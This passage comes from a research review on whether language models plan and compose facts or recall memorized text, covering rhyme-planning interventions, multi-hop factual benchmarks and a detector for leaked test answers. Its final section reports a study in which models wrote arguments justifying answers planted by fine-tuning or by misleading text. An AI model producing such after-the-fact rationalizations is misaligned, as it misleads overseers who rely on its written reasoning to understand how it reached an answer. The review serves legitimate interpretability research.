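Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The cosine between the directions fitted to the two versions averaged only 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The new direction still separated the two groups, but an investigator would have to find the direction again for each version of a model.

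### Recalling a fact and choosing a rhyme

Recall might also tend to occur in particular layers, but the evidence conflicts on which ones. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) places recall in the early and middle layers of Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models, and reasoning in the deeper layers. Disabling the recall components reduced factual precision by up to 15% and left reasoning intact.

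In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) found heads involved in factual recall in late layers instead. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for a model settling on an answer early, with no later layer correcting it. For 89 pairs of factual prompts in Llama 3.2 1B, Jacopin replaced the activations at the subject of one prompt with those from the other. Doing this in the first four layers changed 22.5% of predictions, and doing it in the last four changed none. For rhymes, Jacopin suppressed the features for one rhyme sound and activated a feature for another.

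In both tasks, Jacopin recorded which attention heads changed what they attended to. The heads that recurred across rhyme prompts were on average 46% of the way through the model, and those for facts were 80% of the way through. None of the five recurring rhyme heads was among the top ten for facts.

That separation is weaker than it sounds. The model has 512 heads, so a random list of five and a random list of ten would usually have none in common. The most prominent head for facts was also the most prominent for one of the rhyme prompts. Jacopin used only a handful of rhyme prompts and intervened differently in the two tasks. In a second model, Gemma 2 2B, the main rhyme heads were in the last third of the layers, so rhyme choice has no fixed depth either.

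A July 2026 revision corrected and narrowed several claims. In these two models, the rhyme intervention works at the last token of the prompt and does nothing at the line break, where Anthropic's researchers found the effect in Haiku. Jacopin also reported that one feature-detection analysis had produced artifacts, though no causal result depended on it. The revision relabeled figures that had mixed individual results with the best of many. The claim that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme is now a hypothesis.

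Even a clean separation would not give a test for recall, because choosing a rhyme is not clearly composition. Jacopin describes both tasks as retrieval-like.

### A detector for one model family

The best candidate for a recognizable trace of recall comes from models that had probably seen a test's questions in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, even after reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that it improves because this training makes leaked answers easier to retrieve. They treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before the training and right afterwards.

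They traced the effect mainly to layers 18–20. Restoring the original MLP weights there cut accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86% but barely affected questions they classed as stable. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations at layer 19 and set its threshold so that it would rarely flag control questions. It flagged 79 of 128 suspect questions, but only 3 of 330 questions from four other benchmarks. Weakening 50 neurons whenever the classifier flagged a question removed 19 of the 128 correct answers.

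For this model, a flag from the classifier is fairly good evidence of a leaked answer, but the classifier missed 38% of the suspect questions, so the lack of a flag is only weak evidence against a leak. All the suspect questions came from a single test, so the classifier may be responding partly to that test's style. A smaller Qwen2.5 model showed a similar pattern in the same layers, but Llama 3.1 8B did not, and Yan and colleagues claim the mechanism only within the Qwen2.5 family. To build such a detector for Haiku, researchers would first need a set of answers they knew it had memorized.

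### Why overlap prevents a general test

None of these signatures is specific enough to classify a new circuit, partly because model families differ. Calibrating separately for each model might deal with those differences. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) points out that it is also unclear how the statistical signs that a text was in the training data relate to the internal representations that researchers have linked to memorization.

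A more basic problem is that recall and computation can overlap. Du and colleagues' models ran the general calculation on the way to a memorized answer, so finding that calculation does not rule out recall. Composition also uses stored facts, so even a perfect detector of recall would respond to the Dallas circuit without showing whether the model had combined its two facts to get the answer.

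## The rhyming-couplet case: planned or remembered?

Because recall has no general signature, investigators have to weigh it against composition one circuit at a time. The best-known claim that a language model plans ahead comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a rhyming couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas example. Rhyme suits this kind of test because the first line limits the choices for the last word of the second long before the model reaches it.

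The prompt asked for a couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model outputs one token at a time, it could have started the second line without having chosen an ending and found a rhyme only at the last word. The researchers call this improvisation, and they expected to see it. If the model were planning, it would choose the last word first and then write a line that leads up to it.

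### What the researchers found at the line break

The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline, the token that ends the first line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". These word features were active at the newline, before the second line began, and they contributed to the output "rabbit" at the end of that line.

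The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it affected the last word only when applied at the newline.

The candidate words also influenced the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku's wording changed to suit "habit", the other candidate, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

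The broadest test used a random sample of 25 poems. The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have no features for the other words, or Haiku may not always plan.

### Could Haiku have remembered the couplet?

If this couplet, or one very like it, was in Haiku's training text, the model may have stored the whole line, including its last word. Features for that word could then become active well before the word is due. In a looser form of recall, the model might have a stored link from "grab it" to "rabbit", strengthened by the word "carrot", and fill in the rest of the line with a stock phrase.

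Early activation of "rabbit" therefore fits recall as well as it fits planning. A second candidate, "habit", is a little harder to explain if the model stored only one couplet, but both rhymes may have appeared in its training data. The position sweep doesn't separate the two explanations either. Lasy and colleagues found that a small set of links can start or stop a whole recitation, so a recited line might also depend on one early position.

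The change in the middle of the line is harder to explain by recall. If the researchers had only damaged a stored line, we would not expect the new wording to suit "habit". Recall could explain it only if the model had also stored a line that ends in "habit" and fits a hungry man and a carrot.

The results with injected words are the hardest to explain by recall. After "There once was a bot named Claude", Haiku's second line ended in "flawed" when nothing was injected. With "green" injected, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the same injection gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green". These endings don't rhyme with the first lines, so they probably didn't come from a remembered couplet. The researchers also chose the word without regard to the poem. To produce these results by recall, Haiku would need a stored line for each pairing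 of a poem with an injected word, and each line would have to suit the poem's subject. A much simpler explanation is that Haiku can write a new line toward a given word.

Parts of that line may still be stored. "Verdant green" is a stock phrase, and composition, as defined here, can use such pieces. The 70% figure also counts only the last word, and "helpful and green" suggests that the model sometimes adds the word to a line that doesn't lead up to it well. As with the swap of Texas for California, the injections show what Haiku can do but don't establish how it wrote the original line about the rabbit. Haiku's training text isn't public, and finding a seven-word line in it wouldn't prove much anyway.

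### Two conditions for planning

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same couplet to define planning. Under its definition, a model plans if it represents a later word internally at an earlier point in the text and that representation shapes every token it writes on the way to that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide a similar definition into two conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen also worked on the original study of Haiku.

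- **Forward planning:** after reading n tokens, the model has a representation of some word or concept that causes it to output that word or concept at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to output earlier words that make the planned word fit.

Both conditions are causal because predicting a model's later output from its activations is too weak a standard for planning. A model that always continues 0, 2, 4, 6 has very predictable future tokens but needs no plan for them. Hanna and Ameisen also consider "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from saying "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition but not the second, since "is" comes next whatever the capital is.

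Recall can easily meet the forward condition, as the Austin example shows. The backward condition is harder for recall to meet, especially if researchers replace the planned word and the model then changes the earlier words to fit the replacement.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is the shortest possible case of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to consider the noun one word early. The dataset had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and 105 of them required "an".

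All five models usually chose "a", the more common article, when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a", even when "an" was correct. Only the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In that model's graph for the example sentence, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an".

When the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun, the models became worse at producing "an". When they raised those features to five times their usual strength on sentences the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that called for "a", so the plan seems to matter mainly when it has to overcome the default.

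Some of this could come from a stored association, in which the "accountant" features directly raise the score of "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting those features while holding all the model's other features fixed. The boost then harmed performance as often as it helped, so the effect depends on intermediate features.

The model might also be treating "an accountant" as one long stored word. The researchers addressed this with a second task, using sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model must choose "is" or "are" before it gives the number, and it is less likely to have stored the verb and the answer as one phrase. The larger models passed, and changing the features for the number changed the verb. Smaller models could work out the number but wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

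An experiment in Chinese is more like the swap of states. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and the right one depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences and swapped the features for the upcoming noun between sentences. The measure word changed to the expected one in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. Ten sentences is a small set, but recalling a stored sentence wouldn't explain why the model produced a measure word that belongs to a different one.

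Hanna and Ameisen chose these tasks because they had probably appeared in the models' training data, and models tend to do better on such tasks. The tasks were not meant to exclude memory. The models mostly failed at a similar task in Spanish, choosing "el" or "la", and had few features for the planned noun. The skill seems specific to particular constructions, and in these examples it extends only one word ahead.

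### Couplets on lines written by a model

For a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen returned to couplets. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked each model to write the second line. They used generated first lines to avoid couplets that the models had memorized.

Using model-written lines makes memorization less likely, but the lines may not be new, because a model asked for a new line can reproduce one from its training text. The model that wrote them belonged to the same family as the models under test, and they may all have learned from much of the same text. Of the five first lines that the researchers print as examples, three begin with "Whispers". One of these ends in "trees", and two of the models followed it with a line ending in "breeze". Even if nobody had written that first line before, the rhyme may be familiar. To know which lines or rhymes are new, someone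 would have to search the training text.

The study found fairly little planning, so any memorized lines matter less than they would if it had found strong planning. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, and its graphs suggest that it mostly looks for the rhyme late. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", with little sign of a plan at the start of the line. About halfway through, features that mark an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which carried over the "-ayed" sound. When the researchers boosted these features early in the second line, the models rhymed too soon and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

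Then, at the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the rhyme's sound and activated those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition.

To check the backward condition, they removed the last word from the second line a model had written under this intervention, and from the one it had written normally. If the model had been writing toward the new rhyme, that rhyme should be more likely at the end of the altered line. But with the intervention still in place, the model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line. The intervention did change the earlier words of the line, but the changes didn't seem to lead up to the new rhyme. The two largest models showed a slight trend in the predicted direction.

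The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Activating such features in the middle of simple children's stories sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the intended word, made sense and adapted the wording to fit. Since "in the night" is itself a stock phrase, the feature may retrieve the phrase as a unit.

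Hanna and Ameisen used a separate transcoder for each layer and concluded that, for couplets, the models plan forward but show no strong backward planning. This partly disagrees with the result for Haiku. In two later papers, however, Jacopin describes the study as reproducing rhyme planning with cross-layer transcoders.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

A simpler method gave a more positive answer. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and used no transcoders. For each of ten rhymes, such as "-ight" or "-ing", they collected lines ending in that sound. They then computed a steering vector:

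steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation on lines with the new rhyme − average activation on lines with the old rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token at the end of the first line and let the model write the second. Adding it at the last word could steer every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

This alone doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation, because a model that looks back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme would also use the altered sound. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the second line leads up to its ending. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word again. For example, it might have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without seeing that the previous line ended in "brick". All 23 models produced the intended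 rhyme more often than chance would predict.

A line recited from memory would pass this test too, since a model that has stored a line can restore its last word without the line before it. The steered version of the test is more informative. The new rhyme could be recovered from steered lines about as often as the old rhyme could from ordinary lines. In one example, Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines diverge after "above", several words before the rhyme. "Golden light" may well be a stored phrase, but the model had to choose it to fit a rhyme the researchers imposed.

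Hanna and Ameisen found so little of this partly because their test kept the first line in place, so the original rhyme was still available and competed with the new one. Maar and colleagues removed that line, which makes a weak effect of the second line's wording easier to see. They also tested whether that effect was above chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the altered line led up to the new rhyme better than the original line did.

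The two studies also differ on the articles "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues steered models at the end of a question, for instance from "elephant" toward "whale", and all 23 models used "an" less and "a" more. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the smallest models never produced "an". But Maar and colleagues used easy questions, most of which small models could answer, and their prompts showed one example of each article. They also measured a change in how often models used each article, which a model can show while still making many mistakes. Their steering vector came from questions whose answers differed in both noun and article, so it may have carried some information about the article directly.

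### Information that is present but unused

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked at this difference in 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

They first trained simple classifiers to predict the final rhyming word from the activations at each position. In the largest model of each family, the classifiers predicted the word clearly better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. On ordinary text, similar classifiers predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So at the line break, the models gather information about the coming rhyme.

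Next, they tested whether the models use it. They ran each model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. When this worked, the second line ended in a word that rhymes with "fear", such as "appear". They used five such pairs of lines and 20 samples for each. The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at one position.

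| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B made substantial use of the newline. Around layer 30, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the last word to the newline, and five attention heads carry most of the information between them. Copying only those heads' contribution changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the best single layer. These estimates are rough because the rate at that layer ranged from 40% to 90% across individual pairs of lines, but the difference from the other models is very large.

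Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, like Haiku, carry information about the rhyme at the newline, but replacing it there hardly affects how their lines end. Early activation of "rabbit" would therefore have been weak evidence by itself for the original claim about Haiku. The Haiku result is persuasive because of the interventions.

### A stress test in small models

In September 2026, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to find Haiku's result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin split it into three claims:

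- The intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the newline, well before the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because the one effective position could be right next to the rhyme. The test covered seven pairings of a model with a cross-layer transcoder, and some were repeated with a different rhyme.

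The first claim held in all seven pairings, though at a different position from Haiku's. Of 444 combinations of a prompt and an injected word, 247 had a detectable effect, always at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme. The effect was strong enough to change the text in only two pairings, where the injected word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

Random controls explain part of this pattern. Jacopin injected random features in three of the pairings, and in 25 of 30 trials the feature's favored word also became more likely only at that last token. Its probability stayed below 0.003, far lower than in the two strong cases. A single peak can therefore just mark the place where any injection most influences the next word. Haiku's peak is more interesting because it came a whole line earlier.

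The evidence did not support the other two claims. Features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common at newlines than in the middle of lines, and injecting a word at the newline had no effect on the rhyme.

These prompts stopped just before the rhyming word, so the models had nothing to plan. Jacopin then ran a test in which the prompt stopped at the newline and the model wrote the whole last line, 8,640 lines in total. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The injection had no lasting effect on the ending, and a typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

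It was still possible that Jacopin had injected the wrong features. The original study found its features by tracing back from a finished line, whereas Jacopin picked features by the words they promote, which favors ones that act on the next word. In one pairing, using a different feature for the same rhyme raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability.

In the final test, which did not use features, Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied all the activations at the newline from one poem to the other. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. That difference could be due to chance, and the test could have detected a change in as few as 1.4% of lines. The activations at the newline did differ between the poems, so the information was present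 there, as in most of Ma and Rui's models, but it had no measurable effect on the rhyme.

Jacopin ran this last test on only one small model and presents the results as a limit on where Haiku's mechanism appears, not a refutation of it.

### Why the results differ

The studies agree better about what happens inside the models than about whether to call it planning.

| Study | Models | Changing the newline redirects the rhyme? | Earlier words prepare for the new ending? |
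|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, in the examples they show |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Not tested separately | Little sign of it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | Clearly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Yes, more in larger models |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | Only in Gemma-3 27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | 4 models, up to 2.6B | No | No |

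The findings about the newline hardly conflict. Jacopin found no effect in small models, and neither of the two larger surveys gives reason to expect one. But size alone can't explain which models use the newline, because Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1 70B does not. Architecture or training must also matter, and nobody has yet identified what makes these Gemma models different.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the words in the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, because the wording of the second line favors its rhyme more than chance would. Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter comparison and find little of this effect in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Both findings can be true if the effect is real but weak. The best open-model parallels to Haiku are Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in which steering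 at the newline changed both the rhyme and the wording that led up to it, but the researchers changed the rhyme sound in general rather than a particular word. None of these studies has reproduced the full original result in an open model, including features for a particular word at the newline.

The failures to find planning are also not evidence of recall. A model that improvises still builds its line, by combining the meaning of the words so far with a sound it looks up near the end. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin forced the first word of each line, and nearly all of these were words the model would hardly ever have used there. Yet 188 of the 720 lines ended on the poem's own rhyme, compared with 220 when Jacopin did not intervene. If the model had been reciting stored lines, forcing the first word should have disrupted the rhyme much more.

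## Testing on questions the model is unlikely to have seen answered

The couplet studies could make memorized lines less likely but could not rule them out. Two-step factual questions allow tighter control, because a researcher can choose two facts that the model knows separately but has probably never read together. If the model answers correctly without writing out any steps, it probably did not recall the answer from a text.

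### How SOCRATES screens its questions

Yang and colleagues, who wrote the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, built such a test in 2024, called SOCRATES. They wanted to exclude both shortcuts that could answer that question. A subject–object shortcut links the first entity directly to the answer, and a relation–object shortcut links a type of question to a common answer, whoever the subject is.

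The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two facts that share a bridge entity, such as a person's birth year and the country that hosted the Olympics that year.
2. Search a large corpus for documents that mention both the first entity and the answer, and discard the question if there are any.
3. Discard questions whose answers a model could guess.
4. Ask the model for each fact separately, and score the two-step question only if it gets both right.

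Most developers don't release their training data, so Yang and colleagues searched a proxy corpus of about 4.8 billion public documents instead. A single page that mentions Johansson in one paragraph and the United States in another is enough for them to discard the question. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts, so a high score on that dataset is weak evidence of composition.

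Step 3 is necessary because some answers are much more common than others. If the United States were the answer to 30% of the questions, a model that always gave it would score 30% without looking anything up.

The resulting score is called latent composability, where "latent" means that the model writes out no steps. Counting only the questions for which the model knows both facts,

latent composability = two-step questions answered correctly ÷ all two-step questions counted

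Suppose a model is asked 1,000 two-step questions and can recall both facts needed for 400 of them. If it answers 60 of those 400 correctly, its latent composability is 15%. If it also answers 30 of the other 600 correctly, its ordinary accuracy is 9%. Latent composability excludes those 30 because a model that can't recall one of the facts can't have combined the two. One drawback is that each model is scored on a different set of questions, and a model that recalls more facts has to combine more of the obscure ones.

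Yang and colleagues ran 41 models on SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 cases. The best models scored about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but 5–6% when it was a year. We would not expect such a large gap if models had one general skill of chaining any two facts, so a claim that a model composes facts needs to specify the kind of fact. The Dallas circuit, which passes through a state, is poor evidence about questions that pass through a year. The Johansson question passes through a year, so a correct answer from one of these models would have been a reason to suspect a shortcut.

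### How a known combination can get past the screen

The search in step 2 matches names, and a text can connect two entities without using the names in the search. A page might call the actress "ScarJo" and the country "America". Adding these aliases to the search would find that page, but would still miss a sentence such as "the Games came to Los Angeles the year she was born" or a page in another language. A model may also guess the answer from a name alone, for example that a person with a Finnish surname was born in Finland.

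The proxy corpus is also a weak point, because a pair of names missing from its 4.8 billion public documents may still be in a closed model's training data. That data can include licensed text and questions written specially for training.

Even a search of the real training documents could miss cases where two names appeared together, because developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence and the model may be able to attend from one document to another. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of packing by training models on the Wikipedia articles behind two sets of multi-step questions. On one set, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 62% of the questions correctly after training on each article separately, and 79% after training on the articles packed six to a sequence.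 This advantage depended on attention between documents and on regrouping them for every pass through the data. However, the models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so the study did not test whether they could combine facts without writing them out.

Prato and colleagues also packed related articles together, and random packing should matter much less. Suppose a training set has a billion documents, packed ten to a sequence. If 10,000 of them mention a person and another 10,000 mention the answer, the expected number of times that the two kinds of document land together is

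10,000 × 9 × (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 0.9

One accidental meeting is unlikely to teach a model much. The risk is greater when a developer groups similar documents on purpose.

### Chains that nobody would write down

Another approach is to link facts that people have no reason to combine. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly any page would connect Tesla and radon this way, though some may mention both.

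Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. The dataset also avoids phrases like "the 17th US president". Writers use that phrase so often to introduce Andrew Johnson that it is almost a second name for him, so a question containing it would have one step fewer than it appears to have. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-step questions correctly, so missing knowledge was not a serious problem, at least for that model.

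| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on four steps. The Gemini figures are a little less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround, counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

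In the prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the numbers from 1 to 300 came after the question. The numbers add no information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before answering. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. There is no obvious reason why recalling a memorized answer would require the extra positions, although they might also help the model recall the separate facts.

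Greenblatt also compared adding two numerical facts with using their sum to look up a third fact. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0% when asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The two sets of questions drew on nearly the same facts. A model can look up both numbers in parallel, but it can't start looking for the element until it has the sum. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in starting a new lookup from a result the model has just computed.

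### Inventing the facts

The surest way to know that a combination is new is to make up the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. They fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts. Each question came in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training examples also included the two-step question, to encourage the models to learn how to combine the facts. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

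The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

One possible reason is the layer-order problem that Johnston and colleagues described, in which a model may find the spouse only after it has passed the layer that stores the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order by chance, so accuracy should be around 50%. Accuracy also did not improve when the researchers forced the right order by training the spouse facts into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones.

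The results changed when only one of the facts was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, then asked who had created that language. The languages were real, and the model already knew their creators. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps, compared with about 65% when asked about the real item directly. No earlier text could have linked an invented person to a real language's creator, so this is some of the best evidence that a language model can combine facts it learned separately.

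The models also did better than chance when both facts were invented but always appeared in the same training document. This is less convincing as evidence of composition because, as Balesni and colleagues suggest, the model can learn from such a document to go directly from the person to the city. The corpus search in SOCRATES is meant to exclude this kind of association.

### Why failure doesn't prove recall

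Later work has shown that a model can know a fact in a form that it can't use as a step in answering a question. The result with two invented facts is therefore weaker evidence that language models can't combine facts and must have memorized the answers to the two-step questions they get right.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied models fine-tuned on new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact, but when asked for the head of state of the person's country, they often named the old country's leader. Shi compared the model's vector for the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person with its usual vector for Japan, in the layers where the second lookup, from country to leader, takes its input. The two vectors were about as far apart after ordinary fine-tuning as before. The training had taught the model to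 say "Japan" without changing the input to the second lookup.

Shi then replaced that vector with the one the original model forms when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%, because the second step already worked but had been getting the wrong input. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% in any model tested.

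A training method that builds in this correction also helped on the half-invented questions from Balesni and colleagues. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real item. The training included no two-step questions. However, these experiments don't explain the failure with two invented facts, because the model always knew the bridge entity already.

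*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a different explanation. In its experiments, models failed whenever the second fact differed from the pattern of their two-step training examples. The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had mainly learned to turn it into an output rather than look up another fact about it. The two accounts disagree about whether the bridge entity takes the right form inside the model, but in both, a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them.

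Sometimes a model hasn't learned to combine facts even when they are all in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 1–2 trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asked a question that required combining two of these statements. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. None of the other models reliably beat guessing. These models were trained only to predict ordinary text, whereas the current open models that Detkov and colleagues tested combined two facts in a prompt every time. A correct answer to a famous two-step question is therefore stronger reason to suspect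 recall when it comes from a small model trained only to predict text.

Tests like SOCRATES screen out questions whose names appear together in text. This removes many famous pairs, which usually appear together somewhere, and leaves more obscure facts. If a model scores lower after screening, the drop may come from the loss of shortcuts or from the model knowing the remaining facts less well. Familiarity can have a large effect. In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on a set of better-known facts, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A fairer comparison would use screened and unscreened questions whose individual facts the model recalls equally reliably.

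Wrong answers can also help show where the model fails. In Shi's tests, between 25% and 56% of the errors on questions that needed a further step were the bridge entity, such as "Japan" in reply to a question about a head of state. A model that makes this error has found the bridge but did not complete the next step. If the model succeeds when both facts are in the prompt, it can combine facts, and the problem is in how it retrieves them or the form in which it stored them.

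### Answers that appear before the bridge

Most descriptions of composition assume that a model works through a chain in order, finding each bridge entity in earlier layers than the item that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions with two, three or four steps. They took a vector from one layer of GPT-J-6B or Llama 3 8B, inserted it into a different prompt, and checked which entity the model then named. This showed the earliest layer from which each item could be read.

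On two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected. The bridge entity was readable at the subject's name from layer 4.6 on average, and the answer was readable at the end of the question from layer 10.1. On four-step questions, however, the answer was readable from layer 4.2, earlier than even the first bridge entity, which was readable from layer 5.6. Vectors from early layers give noisy readings, but the four-step result held after the researchers filtered them.

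They propose that the early layers recall many loosely related items at once, sometimes including the final answer, and that later attention layers select among them. They tested this by disrupting activations and found that the early recall of later items influenced the model's choice, most strongly in the weaker model and on longer questions.

This could describe how models compose long chains, or it could mean that they often don't compose them. Liu and colleagues selected questions that the models had answered correctly, without checking whether the subject and answer appear together in training text. Based on their counts, Llama 3 8B answered 59% of the two-step questions for which it knew every separate fact, and 41% of both the three-step and four-step ones. If the model had to complete every step, adding a fourth should have lowered its accuracy. In Greenblatt's test, which was designed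 to block shortcuts, much stronger models were near chance on four steps. The two tests' questions differ in other ways too, but shortcuts are a likely reason why Llama 3 8B did so well on the long chains.

The hop-by-hop account therefore looks unreliable for longer questions, where an early answer may come from a direct association. The study found no such reversal on two-step questions, so it isn't evidence against the Dallas circuit.

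### Recall behind written reasoning

All these tests make the model answer immediately, but reasoning models write out a long series of steps first. The steps may look like composition even if the answer comes from memory. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put reasoning and memory in conflict, using multiple-choice questions that each model had originally answered correctly.

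To influence the written reasoning, the researchers added a misleading sentence to the end of it, such as a claim that a reliable expert favors option B. To influence memory, they fine-tuned the model to associate the question with a particular wrong answer. Both methods changed some answers in every model and subject they tested. When the two methods favored different wrong answers, R1-Llama-8B, which had learned to reason by imitating the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, gave each of those answers about 38% of the time. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic questions, both figures fell to about 26%.

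Sometimes the model also wrote an argument that led to the planted answer. An investigator who read only the text could conclude that the model had worked out the answer.

A small group of attention heads seems to affect which source determines the answer. In R1-Llama-8B, the researchers picked the 5% of heads whose activations best predicted whether the model would give a planted answer. When they restored those heads' activations to their values from before the planting, the model returned to its original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads.

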